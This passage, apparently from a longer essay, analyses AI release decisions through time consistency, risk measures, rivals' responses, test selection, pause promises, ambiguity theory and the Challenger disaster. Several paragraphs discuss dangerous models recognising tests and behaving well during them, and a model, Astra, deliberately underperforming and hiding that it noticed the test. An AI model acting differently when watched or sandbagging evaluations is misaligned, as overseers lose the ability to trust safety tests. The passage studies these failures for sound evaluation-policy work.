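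Irreversibility also creates a difficulty with the timing of a release. In the worked model, the chance of catastrophe was 0.11 before the test, 0.02 after a good result and 0.2 after a bad one. Suppose the release also brings a benefit worth 1.5, and the developer judges it by the average harm minus the benefit. The average harm today is 1.1, so today's figure is 1.1 − 1.5 = −0.4. Tomorrow, after the test, the figure will be −1.3 or 0.5. These average −0.4, so the judgements are consistent. Any figure of zero or less is acceptable, so the developer may release today.

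The developer would do better to wait a day and release only after a good result. That plan's figure is ½ × (−1.3) + ½ × 0 = −0.65, ignoring any loss from the delay. If the developer could undo a release completely, waiting would have no advantage, because it could release today and withdraw the model after a bad result. Checking only whether a release passes today's limit leaves out the value of learning before an irreversible step, so the developer has to include waiting among the plans it compares.

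### Releases that change the odds

An AI release can change the danger that other models pose, whereas a bank that buys a few bonds doesn't make the issuer more likely to default. Rivals may cut their testing short to catch up, while defenders may use the new model to repair security flaws. Holding a model back also has effects if customers turn to a less careful company.

Karni and Vierø's way of describing outcomes offers a repair. In their framework, a state of the world specifies what each available action would lead to. With two actions and two results, there are four states, and a developer might give them these chances:

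| State of the world | Chance |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe whether or not the developer releases | 8% |
| Catastrophe only if it releases | 5% |
| Catastrophe only if it holds back | 2% |
| No catastrophe either way | 85% |

Suppose each state specifies whether a catastrophe would happen with a release and whether one would happen without it. If the probability is 8% that a catastrophe would happen either way, 5% that it would happen only with a release, and 2% that it would happen only without one, then the chance of catastrophe is 13% with a release and 10% without. The probabilities of these states don't depend on the decision, so the developer can apply a risk measure to each option in the usual way. The 5% might include two percentage points for harm from the model itself and three for harm from rivals rushing in response, which an assessment of the model alone would miss.

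The list of states soon becomes unmanageable. Ten possible forms of release with three possible results each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. A more serious weakness is that nobody ever sees the result of the option the developer rejected. If the developer raises from 2% to 6% its probability for the state in which a catastrophe happens only if it holds back, and takes those 4 points from the safe state, holding back has a risk of 14% and the release looks safer. Later events could hardly refute that estimate. Policy clauses that allow a developer to count only its marginal risk are hard to check for the same reason.

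### Tests that the developer chooses

Mathematicians usually take the flow of evidence as given. Bielecki and colleagues represent it as a collection of known events that grows over time, and the assessor does not control what arrives. But a developer affects this evidence by deciding which tests to run and when to stop.

An honest developer can raise its chance of getting approval by choosing its tests, even though it can't lower its average estimate of the risk that way. Whichever test it runs, the estimates it could reach afterward average out to the one it holds now. Suppose a model has an 11% chance of being dangerous, meaning that its release would cause a catastrophe, and the limit for release is 5%. A perfect test would clear the model 89% of the time. A weaker test that never flags a safe model but catches only 58% of dangerous ones would clear it 94% of the time. After a pass, the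 chance of danger would be 0.0462 ÷ 0.9362, or 4.9%, just inside the limit. A developer that mainly wants permission to release would prefer the weaker test. It could still report every result truthfully and satisfy time consistency.

To prevent this, somebody other than the developer could choose the tests, or the developer could publish the list before testing and report all the results. Neither measure would be enough if the model can tell it is being tested. For example, a better test might catch 90% of the dangerous models that don't recognise it, but none of those that do, because they always behave well during the test.

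| How often a dangerous model recognises the test | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|
| Never | 1.2% |
| Half the time | 6.4% |
| Always | 11% |

With a limit of 5%, the same pass justifies a release only in the top row. If each new model recognises tests more often than the last, a developer that interprets every pass the same way becomes more lenient even though its policy stays the same.

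The developer could estimate how often the model recognises a test and discount the results accordingly, or rely more on records of ordinary use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. But a model that can deliberately underperform undetected, as Astra could under pressure from testers, may also be able to hide that it has noticed the test. Allowing for recognition therefore leaves a range of estimates, whose width depends on the behaviour the tests were supposed to measure.

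### A promise that is best to make and tempting to break

Rivals also respond to what they expect a developer to do later. Economists call the resulting problem "time inconsistency". *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. If people believed the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will find it best to protect them. So they build there anyway, and the government has the army's engineers build the dams.

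The same thing happens with inflation in Kydland and Prescott's model, where

unemployment = λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation) + the natural rate,

and λ is a positive constant. A government can lower unemployment only by causing more inflation than people expected. People understand the temptation and expect the extra inflation, so the country ends up with higher prices and no more jobs. The government knows how the economy works and has the same aims throughout. It fails because it chooses the best action at each date, when people have already formed their expectations.

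A developer that promises to pause if its next model proves dangerous could be in this position. The invented figures below are losses to society as a whole, and everybody is trying to minimise them.

| | The developer pauses | The developer goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals slowed down because they trusted the promise | 6 | 5 |
| Rivals raced because they didn't | 10 | 8 |

The promise is worth making because a loss of 6 is better than a loss of 8. But once rivals have slowed down, the worst of the race is over and a pause mostly delays benefits, so the developer prefers a loss of 5 to a loss of 6 and goes ahead. Rivals foresee this and race, so the loss is 8.

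Changing the risk measure can't make the developer keep its promise, because nothing in the table is uncertain. By the axioms of normalisation and sure amounts, the risk of a certain loss of 6 is 6, so every measure gives the same table. The developer breaks its promise even though the time-consistency equation holds for each entry. Shapiro and Pichler's result that a consistent planner can keep to a best plan doesn't apply, because rivals' conduct, unlike prices and rainfall, depends on what the planner intends to do. In Kydland and Prescott's words, planning is "a game against rational economic agents" and not against nature.

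The word "consistent" is confusing here. The committee that awarded Kydland and Prescott the Nobel Prize (2004) described a "time consistency problem" in policy, but they call a policy consistent if it is best at each date given what has already happened. In their sense, the developer that breaks its promise and ends up with 8 is consistent.

The developer needs a way to bind itself, like the law against building on the flood plain that Kydland and Prescott mention. In the table, any penalty above 1 for going ahead would make the developer pause, provided that it couldn't escape the penalty by rewriting its policy first. But if rivals never trusted the promise and are racing anyway, going ahead is better than pausing (8 against 10), so the developer could defend breaking the promise. Anthropic defended version 3.0 in roughly this way.

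### Whether consistency is worth having

All these repairs assume that an assessor should want to be consistent. Decision theorists disagree about this, mainly when the assessor has several probability models and can't choose between them. Developers are often in that position. Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019), in *Ambiguity and awareness*, connect this uncertainty about models with the problem of unlisted dangers, because the right probabilities may depend on possibilities that the assessor hasn't thought of.

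In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) argue for time consistency. Their decision-makers judge each option by its worst average result over a set of models, and can't bind themselves to a plan. If a decision-maker's ranking today conflicts with tomorrow's, the rankings alone don't determine what they will do, and the theorist has to assume which ranking prevails. Consistency removes the conflict. It also determines how to revise the whole set of models after news, which theorists had not agreed on. Under Epstein and Schneider's axioms, the decision-maker must update every model by Bayes' rule, and the set must contain every model that one can build by combining parts of the models in it.

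They admit that the requirement "may be limiting", and the urn in Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort's experiment shows how limiting it can be. It held 10 yellow balls and 20 that were blue or green, so the chance of yellow was exactly 1/3. Suppose the assessor will first learn whether the ball is green. The chance of green could be anything from 0 to 2/3. If the ball isn't green, the chance of yellow could be anything from 1/3, if all the others are blue, to 1, if none are. Pasting allows any value in the first range to be combined with any value in the second, so the overall chance of yellow runs from 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 up to 1. To be consistent, the assessor has to give up the exact figure of 1/3, the one thing that was certain about the urn. A developer that knew the overall rate of some kind of accident, but not how it divided among causes, could lose that knowledge in the same way.

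Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, draw a different lesson from such conflicts. They think that the dislike of unknown odds is itself the mistake. Their urn has 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion, and a winning bet pays 10. Suppose yellow always wins, and if the ball isn't yellow, the player will be told so and can bet on black or red. Like most of the cautious participants in Dominiak and colleagues' experiment, a cautious player plans one bet and then prefers the other, switching from red to black on hearing that the ball isn't yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find something embarrassing in every way of handling this conflict:

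- A player who doesn't foresee the switch may pay a small fee for the chance to bet on red, then bet on black. The player ends up with a bet on "black or yellow" minus the fee, although the same bet was available without it.
- A player who foresees the switch would rather not hear whether the ball is yellow.
- A player who sticks to the plan lets past spending decide. Suppose yellow wins only for players who have paid 3 in advance. A cautious player finds this price worth paying and plans to bet on red, but at a price of 4 would keep the money and plan to bet on black. Once the ball turns out not to be yellow, the choice and the odds are the same in both cases, and only the money already spent differs.

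One explanation for the dislike of unknown odds is that people learn it in situations where an opponent can manipulate the odds, then wrongly carry it over to experiments with urns. On this view, the caution is rational when there is such an opponent. Developers do face such opponents, because attackers look for the weakest safeguard, so even on this view a developer should be pessimistic about misuse. The argument gives less support to pessimism about accidents, unless the model itself is working against the tests.

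Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that a theorist can have only two of three things: complete freedom in attitudes to unknown odds, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and consistency over time. He agrees that it is irrational to overlook one's own later switch, but denies that the player who refuses to hear about the yellow ball dislikes information. If the player could commit to red in advance, hearing the news would do no harm. The player is avoiding the switch to black, which would reduce the guaranteed chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/3. Siniscalchi adds that if people have thought their preferences through and still hold them, a theorist who is embarrassed by them is only reporting a personal taste. Nehring (2009) goes further and argues that a choice meant to be robust may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

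Siniscalchi has the stronger argument about individuals, because logic doesn't require a reflective person to give up caution about unknown odds. But his account is less reassuring about developers, because a developer that expects to abandon a good plan after a test, and can't bind itself to the plan, has a reason to skip the test. Outsiders have an interest in preventing that. The developer could become time consistent, or it could give a board or a regulator the power to enforce the plan, so that it can look at the results without then abandoning the plan.

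The two weak forms of consistency allow many risk measures that full consistency excludes. Roorda and Schumacher show that if any greater loss always counts as riskier, the two together still allow at most one later measure for a given initial one. An assessor who requires only these forms then can't pick a convenient new standard after news arrives.

### Consistent and wrong

A developer can satisfy the strictest form of time consistency and still be reckless. The entropic measure satisfies the time-consistency equation even when γ is negative, which describes a risk-seeking developer. With γ = −0.5, the release in the worked model has a risk of 0.23 today, compared with 5.69 for γ = 0.5. Tomorrow the risk will be 0.04 after a good test result and 0.44 after a bad one. With a tolerance of 1, this developer releases the model whatever the test shows, although a bad result means a 20% chance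 of catastrophe. A developer using a cautious measure with a high enough tolerance would make the same decisions.

Organisations can also reach a lax standard gradually, by keeping each decision in line with the last. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described such a case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had expected hot gas to cause them no damage. When rings came back eroded from early flights, engineers found that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal, so they judged the risk acceptable. Later flights brought more damage, and each time the engineers and managers compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that people had mostly followed the rules, and that their decisions looked reasonable to them because the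 decisions were consistent with earlier ones.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. They wanted to launch only if the booster joints were at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA's managers challenged the advice, pointing out, among other things, that it conflicted with Thiokol's own record of approving the joints, that no existing launch rule set such a limit, and that the engineers' evidence on temperature was mixed. Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. A joint failed the next day, and all seven crew members died.

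The launch decisions were consistent in the everyday sense that each matched the one before, which is different from time consistency. Each flight was a new risk, and the erosion was evidence that the engineers did not fully understand the joint. An assessor with a fixed measure should have raised the estimated risk after the first damaged ring and compared the new estimate with the original tolerance. NASA and Thiokol instead let each approval help define what was acceptable. The engineers who objected that evening were right to break with precedent.

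A developer could drift in the same way when a model is close to a disputed threshold. If it approves one model despite doubts and nothing goes wrong, it may find it easier to approve the next with slightly greater doubts. A release that causes no harm is some evidence of safety, but even if each release had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 60% chance that ten in a row caused none.
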